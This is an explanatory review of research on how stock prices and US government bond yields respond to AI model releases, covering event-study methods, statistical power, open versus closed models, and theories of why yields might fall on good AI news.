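A model counts as "frontier" if its developer is Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI, so xAI's Grok 4 counts among the others. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising, matters here because the most sensitive companies had gained 14% over most of the previous year and the least sensitive only 3%.

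The evidence that investors respond to frontier releases and ignore the rest is fairly weak. After the market adjustment, the averages for frontier and other releases differ by 0.8 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.6, so its t-statistic is only around 1.35. The paper also reports windows of two and six days and one further adjustment, which makes 15 results for frontier releases. Four have a t-statistic above 2, and none of those four adjusts for anything beyond the market.

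The most sensitive shares also beat the least sensitive in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34%, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole period. At that rate, three days without a release would produce a gap of about 0.2%, which leaves roughly 0.9 points of the unadjusted 1.13% for the releases themselves. The steady part of the gap might be a reward for holding shares that are risky if AI disappoints, or it might come from investors gradually learning which companies AI helps. The researchers leave both possibilities open, and two years of data is too little to tell which is right. They find no such gap among shares listed in mainland China.

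R1 shows why the dating rule matters. The event study dates R1 to its release on 20 January 2025, a market holiday, so the three-day window ends on 22 January and misses Nvidia's fall on the 27th. The six-day window starts on the first trading day after the release and includes the fall. Over six days, the average gap around frontier releases is 1.73% before adjustment and 0.93% after adjusting for the five factors and momentum.

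### Nvidia and the wider market

A gap between two groups of companies doesn't show whether share prices overall rise or fall. Andrews and Farboodi, who mainly study US government bond yields before and after 30 model releases, also checked the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price. From 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after, both tended to follow their average path around randomly chosen placebo dates, apart from short stretches early in the window. The comparison is essential for Nvidia because its price rose so much between 2022 and 2025 that almost any set of dates would show a gain.

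Splitting the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed afterward gave the same result. Nvidia's share price did not move unusually around the 17 "faster" releases, after which the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, or around the 13 "slower" ones.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* uses a wider set of 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. That would make sense if investors thought free models took business from the large technology companies. But when the sample includes 2025, the difference for the S&P 500 shrinks to about zero, and Google and Amazon do slightly better around open-weight releases. Many of the estimates are not statistically significant in either period, so they are weak evidence of what investors think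 about open-weight models.

### News about the risks of AI

Investors might also care about news of AI's risks. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI and risk from 2016 to 2025 and turned them into daily measures of news coverage on four topics: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how sensitive each company's shares were to unexpected changes in each measure, and checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns afterwards.

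Only the misinformation measure gave a reliable result. The companies most sensitive to it earned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for common factors. Despite its name, the measure peaked mostly on news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and US executive orders. Shen concludes that investors want a higher return for holding companies that suffer when AI policy is unclear. The result also holds for the years before ChatGPT, so recent progress in AI can't be the main reason for it.

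The articles did not provide a usable measure of failures of AI systems themselves. The study therefore can't show whether fear of dangerous AI, like the fear that spread in September 2026, affects share prices.

### Why averages are small when single moves are large

In the earlier example, a release had an 80% chance of success, and the share price rose from 116 to 120 after a success or fell to 100 after a failure. Ten such releases would on average bring eight gains of 4 and two losses of 16, which add up to zero. If investors' forecasts are right on average, the average return around releases is zero apart from a small reward for risk, however much each release matters.

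The average therefore measures whether releases kept surprising investors in the same direction, and is a poor guide to how important the releases were. The size of the moves, up or down, would be a better one. Eisfeldt and colleagues report that shares in more exposed companies became more volatile around ChatGPT's launch.

The average is also smaller because investors learn some of the news before the official date. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes that bets on GPT-5's release date began to move four days ahead, and that information about how much better the model would be had been coming out gradually for months. Government institutes in the US and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it.

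When price changes are averaged over many releases, good and bad surprises offset each other. If each of the 17 faster releases raised Nvidia's price by 2% and each of the 13 slower ones lowered it by 2%, the average over all 30 would be a gain of only 0.27%. Splitting the releases by the change in forecasts should solve this, but it may not for Nvidia, because a release that brings general AI closer can be good or bad news for a chipmaker, depending on how the developer achieved it. R1, for example, was impressive AI research but terrible for Nvidia's shares, because it suggested that AI needed fewer chips.

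Within an index, gains at some companies also offset losses at others. After ChatGPT's launch, for example, shares in publishing and computing companies rose while shares in finance and transport companies fell.

### How small an effect 30 releases can reveal

Even a real average effect may be too small to see. Random daily moves partly cancel over time, so their total grows with the square root of the number of days. Averaging over events reduces the noise by the square root of the number of events. For a share with a daily standard deviation of 3%, a three-day window and 30 releases,

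standard error = 3% × √3 / √30 ≈ 0.95%

An average effect smaller than roughly 1.9% would be indistinguishable from noise. Nvidia's 17% fall came on one of the most famous days for AI shares, but averaged with 29 releases that had no effect, it comes to −0.57%, which is too small to detect.

The next table repeats the calculation for other assets and windows. The daily standard deviation is about 1% for a broad index. For a share like Nvidia, it is about 3%, or about 2% after subtracting the market's effect.

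| Daily standard deviation | 1-day window | 3-day window | 61-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.4% |

The last column is for the window that Andrews and Farboodi use. On these figures, their test could easily miss an average effect on Nvidia of 5%, and it is probably less sensitive than the figures suggest because many of their windows overlap. Their finding rules out a very large average effect on Nvidia but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

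Estimates will improve only slowly as more models are released. If the true average effect were 1%, a study of 30 releases with a three-day window would have about an 18% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require around 210 releases, or 13 years of releases at the 2025 rate of 16 release dates a year.

Comparing groups of companies is a quicker way to reduce the noise, because it removes the market's moves and most company-specific news. The standard errors in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* imply that the gap in returns between its two groups has a daily standard deviation of only about 1.5%. That is why the paper could detect an effect of 1% with 29 releases, while a study of Nvidia alone could not.

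## US government bond yields around 30 model releases

In the July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, long-term US government bond yields fell by more than ten basis points on average around 30 model releases and were still lower six weeks later. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 1%. The price typically changes by about 0.6% in a day, against 3% for Nvidia's shares, so a 1% effect is easier to detect in bonds. Thirty releases are too few to reveal a moderate effect on Nvidia's share price.

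*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the investment firm PIMCO, cites this result as evidence that AI may hold interest rates down, although many people expect AI to push them up.

### Bonds with no link to AI

A new AI model doesn't change the number of dollars the US government owes its bondholders. If its release still moves yields, investors are probably changing their minds about something larger than the profits of a few companies, such as economic growth or the government's finances.

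Andrews and Farboodi use yields on ordinary Treasury bonds, which pay fixed amounts, and on Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so that their yield is a return after inflation. If both yields fall, lower expected inflation can't be the whole reason. For each kind of bond, the paper uses the yield on a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment when it matures. The Federal Reserve estimates these yields from the prices of bonds that investors trade.

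### Choosing the dates

The releases were chosen by a rule, to avoid picking ones already famous for moving markets. The rule counts major updates to the main series of models from the companies that most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. Those companies were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each had a model in the top five in at least 47% of the saved rankings that included the company, and no other developer exceeded 6%.

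The 31 releases run from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They fall on 30 dates because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

The rule still leaves room for judgement, and two versions of the paper use different but reasonable lists of releases. The September 2025 version dates Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024 and o1 to 5 December 2024. The newer version dates Grok 1.5 to 15 May and replaces o1 with o1-preview, which came out on 12 September.

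The sample has also grown to 30 releases, from 15 in the first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). That version covered only 2023 and 2024 because tariffs and other policy changes began in 2025. More than half of the 30 dates are from 2025.

### Separating releases that come close together

The authors measure yields from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after it, and also over a shorter window of 15 days either side. In 2025 an average trading day fell within nearly four of the longer windows and about two of the shorter ones. A simple average would count the same change in yields several times, so they use a regression:

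change in yield on day t = sum of a(j) over all releases near day t + unexplained part

Here j is the number of trading days since a release, with negative numbers for days before it, and a(j) is the average effect on that day's change in yields. For example, 6 August 2025 was one day after Claude Opus 4.1 and one day before GPT-5, so with the shorter windows the regression models that day's change in yields as a(1) + a(−1). The total effect of a release is the sum of the a(j), estimated from the whole sample, over every day in the window.

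In the paper's results, yields seem to react to some kinds of release and not to others, which casts doubt on the method's assumption that every release has the same effect.

### What ten basis points is worth

A ten-basis-point fall in yield means a price rise of about 1% for a ten-year zero-coupon bond and nearly 3% for a thirty-year one. An ordinary thirty-year Treasury bond would gain only about 1.7%, because its owner receives some of the money earlier, as interest.

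Bond prices rose as yields fell. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly reports the fall in yields but wrongly states that prices fell too. In the same article, Andrews said he had thought growth expectations might rise around releases, which would normally push yields up, and that he found the decline "very, very surprising".

### Three tests for luck

Yields move a lot even without news about AI. If the ten-year yield's daily changes have a standard deviation of 6 basis points, its change over 31 trading days has a standard deviation of about 33, so a fall of 10 basis points around a single release is almost no evidence that the release affected yields. Averaging over 30 releases would reduce the standard error to about 6 basis points if the windows didn't overlap. An average fall of 10 basis points could then easily be due to chance, but a fall of 20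 probably wouldn't be.

Andrews and Farboodi use three tests that rest on different assumptions. The placebo test compares the change in yields around the actual releases with the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. It assumes that the timing of releases within each year is as good as random.

The time-shift test keeps the real release dates and slides the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. With a shift of 50, the regression pairs each release with yields from 50 trading days later. If releases lower yields, the true pairing should show a larger fall than nearly all the shifted ones. Because the release dates don't change, the test remains valid even if companies time their releases in response to each other. But it assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period, which is questionable because the Federal Reserve raised interest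 rates, held them and then cut them during that time. The test also needs 199 trading days of yields after the last release it includes, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

The rank-correlation test ranks the releases by how much yields changed and by how much the Metaculus forecast date for general AI changed, then measures how well the two rankings agree. Random shuffles of one ranking show how much agreement to expect by chance.

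Each test covers 12 yields, seven on Treasury bonds and five on TIPS, so at least one may well show a large change by chance. The authors therefore compare the largest change among the 12 with the largest change that arises by chance. The table gives the resulting p-values, which are the probabilities of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

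| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Placebo dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster | Placebo dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower | Placebo dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

For all releases together, the evidence is borderline. The fall in yields passes the placebo test with the shorter window but fails it with the longer one, which the authors prefer. The failure is only weak evidence against an effect, because the longer window adds 30 days on which little seems to happen, raising the noise by about 40% without making the fall larger. But testing two windows gives two chances of finding a significant result. Doubling the smaller p-value to correct for this gives 0.078, which narrowly misses the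 usual 0.05 threshold.

In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether yields moved more than usual around releases, in either direction. They had expected larger moves but didn't find them. This is only weak evidence against an effect. If yields typically move by 33 basis points over such a window anyway, an extra shift of 10 basis points in one direction would make the average size of the moves only about 5% larger, which is too small a difference to detect with 15 releases.

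### Faster and slower releases

If news of progress causes the fall in yields, the fall should be largest around releases that made progress look faster. Andrews and Farboodi test this by comparing 17 releases they class as faster with 13 they class as slower. They sort the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after.

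Yields fell clearly only around the faster releases. The placebo test gives a p-value of 0.007 with the shorter window and 0.040 with the longer one. Around the slower releases, the changes in yields are small enough to be due to chance. Splitting the releases by the optimistic or pessimistic end of the forecasts, instead of the median, gives similar results.

That contrast alone doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because 13 releases give a noisier estimate than 17 and could hide a real fall in yields. A more direct comparison across releases is the rank correlation between the change in the forecast date and the change in the ten-year Treasury yield, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With the shorter window it is 0.50, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast date moved earlier by the most. With the longer window it is 0.15. Extra noise alone would reduce the correlation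 to about 0.36, but an estimate from 30 releases could easily be off by 0.2, which could explain the rest of the drop.

The p-value of 0.003 for this test is probably too small, because the test treats releases with overlapping windows as independent. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini came out on 30 and 31 January 2025, so their 31-day windows share 30 days. The changes in yields and forecasts must have been nearly the same for both releases. Other pairs overlap in the same way, such as Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 17 and 18 November 2025.

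The forecast is also an imperfect measure of what a release revealed. Metaculus forecasters predict when a single system will pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. A very good language model may hardly change that date if forecasters are waiting for better robots. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in these forecasts around releases from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for an easier version, "weakly general" AI, did move to earlier dates.

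Yields didn't rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around a faster release and 0.5 points around a slower one. But the probability has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

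### Yields rise around open-weight models

The 30 dates leave out releases by Meta, DeepSeek and other developers whose main models are open-weight. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the Columbia University economist Daniel Björkegren, includes these developers and covers 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases up to August 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about ten around the median open-weight release. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

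Björkegren also used a regression to separate the effects of overlapping releases, and the regression gives larger changes. The table shows these changes in basis points, with p-values in brackets.

| Yield | Closed | Open-weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year Treasury | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| Ten-year Treasury | −19.5 (<0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (<0.01) |
| Thirty-year Treasury | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (<0.01) |
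| Thirty-year TIPS | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |

The fall around closed releases and the gap between the two groups hold up well when the method changes. The rise around open-weight releases is less certain. It could be due to chance if, for instance, the sample stops at the end of 2024 or the window is cut to five days either side of a release. The p-values are slightly too small. When Björkegren tested the method on random dates, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time.

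Andrews and Farboodi also have some evidence for this. When they add 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek, the fall in yields around faster releases remains but becomes less significant.

Open-weight models are also usually less capable than closed ones, and more often Chinese. But Björkegren found no comparable gap between stronger and weaker models, between models closer to and further from the frontier, or between Chinese and other open-weight models. This counts somewhat against the idea that yields respond to technical progress as such, since a better open-weight model is also progress.

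The ten-year yield usually rose around the release of an open-weight model, but it fell by ten basis points on the day Nvidia's shares crashed over DeepSeek's R1. R1 is therefore a poor guide to open-weight releases in general.

### Why the two studies disagree about forecasts

Björkegren also sorted releases by whether the date on the same Metaculus question moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in yields. This conflicts with the most striking result in the newer paper.

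The most likely reason is that Björkegren's comparison mixes closed and open-weight models. If impressive closed models lower yields and impressive open-weight models raise them, the two effects cancel when a study puts both into one "faster" group. Björkegren considered this and split the releases by both model type and whether forecasts moved earlier. Among closed models, yields fell more when forecasts moved earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi found. Among open-weight models, the difference was very slightly reversed. But Björkegren calls these estimates extremely imprecise, so they are consistent with the newer result but do not confirm it.

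The lists of dates also differ, with only 18 of the newer paper's 30 dates appearing as closed releases in Björkegren's. Of the other 12, five are too recent for that list, and most of the rest are missing because the studies count different versions of a model. On 5 August 2025, the newer paper counts Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.1, while Björkegren counts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released the same day. Any change in yields that day therefore goes into the estimate for closed models in one study and for open-weight models in the other.

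With so few releases, a handful of changes like these could determine whether forecasts appear to matter, so the contrast between faster and slower releases is less certain than a p-value of 0.007 suggests.

### The fall begins before the release

In the newer paper, yields move normally until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then start to fall. Leaks are an unlikely explanation, because the known ones, such as METR's week of early access to GPT-4.5, start closer to the release. Probably too few people know about a model two or three weeks early and trade on it to move one of the largest and most liquid markets in the world.

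In Björkegren's daily estimates, the ten-year yield falls by a total of 19.5 basis points around a closed release. By two days before the release, it has fallen by 10.4 basis points. It falls by another 5.9 over the three days around the release and by 3.2 over the next 14 trading days. More than half of the fall therefore comes before most investors could have known how good the model was.

The fall in yields around the release itself has some independent support. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, found that the ten-year yield fell 6.6 basis points over three days and 9.0 over fifteen around 17 releases. They give no margin of error. If the yield's daily changes have a standard deviation of 6 basis points, the standard error is about 2.5 for the three-day figure and 5.6 for the fifteen-day figure. The three-day figure is therefore stronger evidence,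 and the shorter window also leaves less time for other news to affect yields.

The regression could also make yields appear to move early. In 2025, a day two weeks before one release was often a few days after another. If the earlier release had an unusually large effect, the method could attribute part of that effect to the days before the later one. But Andrews and Farboodi also found an early start in their 2025 version, which used fewer releases. In that version, yields began to fall two to five days before a release, which would fit the known leaks much better.

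### Other news in the same weeks

Companies don't choose release dates at random. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. This would bias the results only if the chosen dates tended to come when yields were falling for other reasons. No AI company can predict yields weeks ahead, but four of the six release dates in 2023 happened to fall in such periods. GPT-4 and Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when worried investors were buying government bonds. The other three dates fell between 3 November and 6 December. The ten-year yield dropped from about 5% in late October to below 4% at the end of December, as inflation slowed and the Federal Reserve signalled that it would cut interest rates.

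Andrews and Farboodi answer this worry in four ways:

- They drop release dates and estimate the effect again. Without any single date, the results are similar. Without any two or three, yields still fall around faster releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant.
- They add measures of surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news to the regression, each with its values over the previous 15 days. The fall around faster releases remains significant for longer-term bonds.
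- They draw the placebo dates from other calendars, including Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation and employment reports, and Treasury auctions. The fall around faster releases is still unusually large for long-term bonds.
- They split the sample into the period up to the end of 2023, the year 2024 and the year 2025. Yields fell around faster releases in all three. Around slower releases they fell in some periods and rose in others.

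The result for 2025 is the most reassuring. It doesn't depend on the bank collapse or the bond rally of late 2023, and seven of that year's 16 dates came after the authors published their first version. A pattern that continues in new data is less likely to result from the choice of method. Still, 2025 has only nine faster releases, several of them close together, and the authors changed the method as well as the sample. A fairer test would settle the method now and apply it to the many models released since December 2025.

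### Too large when added up

The ten-year yield rose from about 3.7% when ChatGPT came out to 4.25% at the end of January 2026. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered the yield by ten basis points, together they would have lowered it by three percentage points. Something else would then have had to raise it by about 3.5 points over the same period, and no obvious candidate is that large.

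Andrews and Farboodi concede that the changes in beliefs needed to explain their results may seem surprisingly large. In their simplest model, the 30 releases would together have cut expected consumption growth by 1.47 percentage points a year. Björkegren made the same objection to the 2025 version of the paper, which implied a fall of 1.5 points over just two years.

A regular fall in yields would also be easy to profit from. An investor who bought ten-year zero-coupon bonds three weeks before each release and sold them three weeks after would have gained about an extra 1% each time. Other investors should notice and buy earlier, until the pattern disappears. Andrews and Farboodi cite research in which Treasury bonds earned a premium of only about 0.03% on days with major economic announcements.

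Yields might rise again between releases. If investors expect a new model every month or so, a month without one is news of slower progress and could undo part of the fall. This may have happened in 2023 and 2024, when releases were further apart. But in 2025, every trading day was within 30 trading days of a release, so yields had hardly any time to rise again between releases.

Including open-weight models makes the total change in yields smaller. Using Björkegren's median changes, 24 closed releases lower yields by 2.4 points and 23 open-weight releases raise them by 2.3, so the two nearly cancel. But each is still implausibly large, and they nearly cancel only when medians are used. The regression estimates for the ten-year yield add up to a fall of 4.7 points for closed releases and a rise of 2.9 for open-weight ones, for a net fall of about 1.7 points.

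The simplest explanation is that yields tend to fall around closed releases, but by much less than the estimates suggest. An average fall of 3 basis points would add up to a more believable 0.9 percentage points over 30 releases. With a standard error of about 6 basis points, a true effect that small would produce an estimated fall of 10 basis points or more about one time in eight. Studies that happen to get large estimates are also the most likely to attract attention.

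## Why bond yields might fall on good news about AI

Even a small fall in yields on good news about AI is puzzling, because standard theory predicts a rise. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (January 2023, revised June 2026), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish define transformative AI as AI that either speeds up world economic growth to more than 30% a year or kills everyone. They conclude that expecting either outcome should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation.

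### Why riches and extinction should both raise rates

People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. In simple form, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

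- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if they will be no richer.
- δ is the yearly chance of an end state, after which savings are useless. Extinction is one such state. The other is abundance so great that an extra dollar adds nothing to anyone's life. The two have the same effect on rates, so bond prices can't tell them apart.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and γ is risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, doubling a person's spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. With growth of 2%, a dollar next year is then worth about 4% less than a dollar now, so lenders want 4% more.
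- v is the variance of growth, a measure of uncertainty. An extra dollar matters most when things go badly, so people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 2 points in yearly growth, this term takes only 0.08 points off the rate. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes off 2 points.

Chow and colleagues give an example with impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and no uncertainty. The real interest rate is then 2% if growth is 1%, and 31% if growth is 30%.

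Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as a gauge of what investors expect, because faster growth can lower share prices. In the formula P = D/(r − g), P is the share price, D is the dividend, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. If γ, the strength of people's preference for steady consumption, is 2, an extra point of growth adds two points to r but only one to g, so the price falls. In their original post, they noted that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades or were badly underestimating it.

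Faster expected growth would not raise interest rates in every case. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable to people as before. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates in both cases. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, similarly objects that growth "is not really one thing".

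### The evidence on growth and rates

Chow and colleagues compared forecasters' ten-year growth expectations with ten-year real interest rates. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds for some countries. For a wider set, drawn from 89 countries, they subtracted forecast inflation and an estimate of default risk from ordinary bond yields. In 12 comparisons of changes over time, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.2 to 1 percentage points higher, with an average of 0.53.

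All 12 estimates are positive, but growth expectations explain at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The correlation doesn't prove that growth expectations move rates, and a planned test of causation using patents was unfinished in the 2023 version. Other researchers, using different measures of real rates, have found a weak or negative link. No country in the data had expected growth anywhere near 30%, so the evidence supports the direction of the prediction much better than its size.

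The evidence on extinction can only be indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. That supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but one person's saving has no effect on a country's interest rates.

### What falling yields would mean

If the formula holds, yields fall because investors expect slower growth, see a smaller chance of an end state, or have become less certain about growth. To tell these explanations apart, Andrews and Farboodi used the prices of inflation-protected bonds to calculate interest rates on loans that start in ten years and last one to ten years. Uncertainty about a lasting growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower the rates on the longest loans most. Slower growth or a smaller chance of an end state should lower all the rates equally.

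Around the 30 releases, these rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more than around other dates, and by almost the same amount for every length of loan. Uncertainty about growth therefore seems to have mattered little, which leaves

0.098 = γ × (fall in g) + (fall in δ)

With γ at 2, growth would have to be 0.098/2 = 0.049 points a year lower to explain the 0.098-point fall in yields on its own. The chance of extinction or abundance would have to be lower by the full 0.098 points, because nothing multiplies δ in the formula. A combination would also work, such as growth 0.03 points lower and the chance of extinction or abundance 0.038 points lower.

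The end-state reading is very hard to believe once the effects of the thirty releases are added up. Together they would have lowered the yearly chance of extinction or total abundance by 2.9 points, so investors would have had to put it at 2.9% or more before ChatGPT. That implies a chance of about 45% or more within 20 years, when few investors were thinking about AI.

Andrews and Farboodi also have evidence that a change in δ was not the only cause. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day are equally useless after an end state, so a change in δ should raise both prices by the same percentage. But at maturities of nine years or more, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation in the long run.

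The fall in expected growth depends heavily on γ. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI*, gave a range of 0.04 to 0.2 percentage points per release for an earlier sample, depending on how much investors dislike risk. If γ is 0.53, the average from the cross-country data, instead of 2, growth expectations would have to fall by 0.18 points per release. Over 30 releases that is 5.5 points, more than the US economy normally grows in a year.

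### Four explanations that don't need slower growth

The formula treats the economy as one person, but the people who gain from AI may not be the people who set bond prices. Suppose owners of shares get most of the gains, while the households that hold safe bonds live mainly on wages that AI threatens. Those households expect to consume less in future, so they save more, and yields fall even though total growth rises. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this kind. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors want for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

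Workers who worry about their jobs may also save more, as PIMCO suggests, even if they are sure the economy will grow. The test with loans of different lengths looked for uncertainty about total consumption, so it might not detect this reason for saving.

Ricardo Caballero argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) that AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a large share of it, and that this extra saving lowers interest rates over time. This explanation of falling yields is more optimistic than Maresca's because it doesn't require anyone to expect lower consumption. But Caballero expects real rates to rise during the boom, while companies are competing for money to invest, and to be lower only once the new capital is in place.

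Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth makes US government debt safer. The Congressional Budget Office estimates, using rules of thumb, that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but spend only $43 billion less on mandatory programmes. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, leaving more money to pay bondholders. Tax revenue rises a little faster than the economy because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while the cost of health programmes depends mainly on how many old people there are.

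They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4% of its market value. If investors priced this in fully, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. The calculation assumes that faster growth raises real rates in the long run, as Chow and colleagues predict. Without that assumption, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

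Congress could use the extra revenue to cut taxes, which would weaken this argument. It cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and the surpluses of the late 1990s disappeared within a couple of years. The estimated sensitivity of yields to growth forecasts also looks too high. Forecasters can easily revise their long-run growth forecasts by a tenth of a percentage point, and it would be surprising if yields moved by 70 basis points each time.

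Andrews and Farboodi also cite the economist Andrew Chen, who considers disasters that people survive. A bond that still pays is extremely valuable to people whom a disaster has left poor, whereas extinction makes bonds useless. Suppose AI brings a 1% yearly chance that consumption halves. With γ at 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much in that case, so the average value of a dollar next year rises by 3% and the interest rate falls by about 3 points. A 1% chance of extinction would instead raise the rate by 1 point. Faster progress could therefore lower yields if investors fear an AI disaster but expect to live through it.

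The table shows how much beliefs would have to change to lower rates by 0.098 points. The last two rows apply the disaster example and the estimate of 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth. Maresca's and Caballero's models don't reduce to a single number in this way.

| What investors change their minds about | Per release | Over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption growth, with γ at 2 | −0.049 points | −1.5 points |
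| Yearly consumption growth, with the cross-country estimate of 0.53 | −0.18 points | −5.5 points |
| Yearly chance of extinction or abundance | −0.098 points | −2.9 points |
| Yearly chance of a disaster that halves consumption | +0.033 points | +1.0 points |
| Yearly productivity growth, through safer government debt | +0.014 points | +0.4 points |

Kung, Lustig and Paron's explanation requires the smallest change, and that change is in the direction one would expect from good news about AI. This is an advantage, but it depends on the high sensitivity of 70 basis points.

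### The case for higher rates

Other economists expect AI to push yields up. Companies that see profitable uses for AI will borrow to build data centres and buy equipment, and workers who expect higher wages may save less. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, made this argument in 2026, and had already modestly raised his estimate of the long-run interest rate because of higher productivity. The same year, a Reuters columnist suggested that bond investors might at last be reacting to AI spending plans, but acknowledged that inflation from high oil prices had also raised yields.

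Wachter and Wachter estimate the effect from how much technology companies are investing in AI. They infer expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, but a safe interest rate only half a percentage point higher. In their model, an extra point of growth would add about a point to the rate if the growth were certain, so the large risk around the forecast must cancel most of the increase. Even investors who are very optimistic about AI might therefore not push yields up much.

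Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (2026) tests whether AI news explains the recent rise in the neutral rate, the short-term real rate to expect once temporary shocks have passed. It uses four models that estimate the neutral rate daily from the prices of inflation-protected bonds, after removing the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. The estimates rose by about a percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021. But in the three-day windows around 26 AI release dates, they fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points.

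This is evidence against the idea that model releases make investors expect higher rates. It is weaker evidence about the investment boom, because companies usually announce their spending plans with their earnings, not when a new model comes out.

The total is only about one basis point per release, whereas Kung, Lustig and Paron found that the ordinary ten-year yield fell 6.6 basis points over windows of the same length. If both figures are right, most of that fall came from lower expected inflation or a smaller term premium, and little from lower expected real rates. That would favour explanations in which bonds become safer or more useful as protection, rather than ones in which investors expect slower growth. The two studies use different sets of dates, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

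### Checking the explanations against other prices

If AI news makes US government debt safer, insurance against a US default should get cheaper. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. If yields fell by ten basis points entirely because default risk fell, the premium should fall by roughly ten basis points too.

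Andrews and Farboodi checked five-year contracts on the US government and found no clear pattern. Around faster releases, the premium differed unusually from its average path around random dates only early in the window. Five-year bond yields did fall, so the lack of a clear pattern can't be because five years is too short for any effect to show.

This counts against the fiscal explanation but doesn't rule it out. The insurance covers missed payments, while a government with too much debt may instead let inflation reduce what it owes. Better public finances could lower ordinary yields by making that inflation less likely, without changing the price of the insurance. But inflation-protected bonds should gain much less from this, and their yields fell too.

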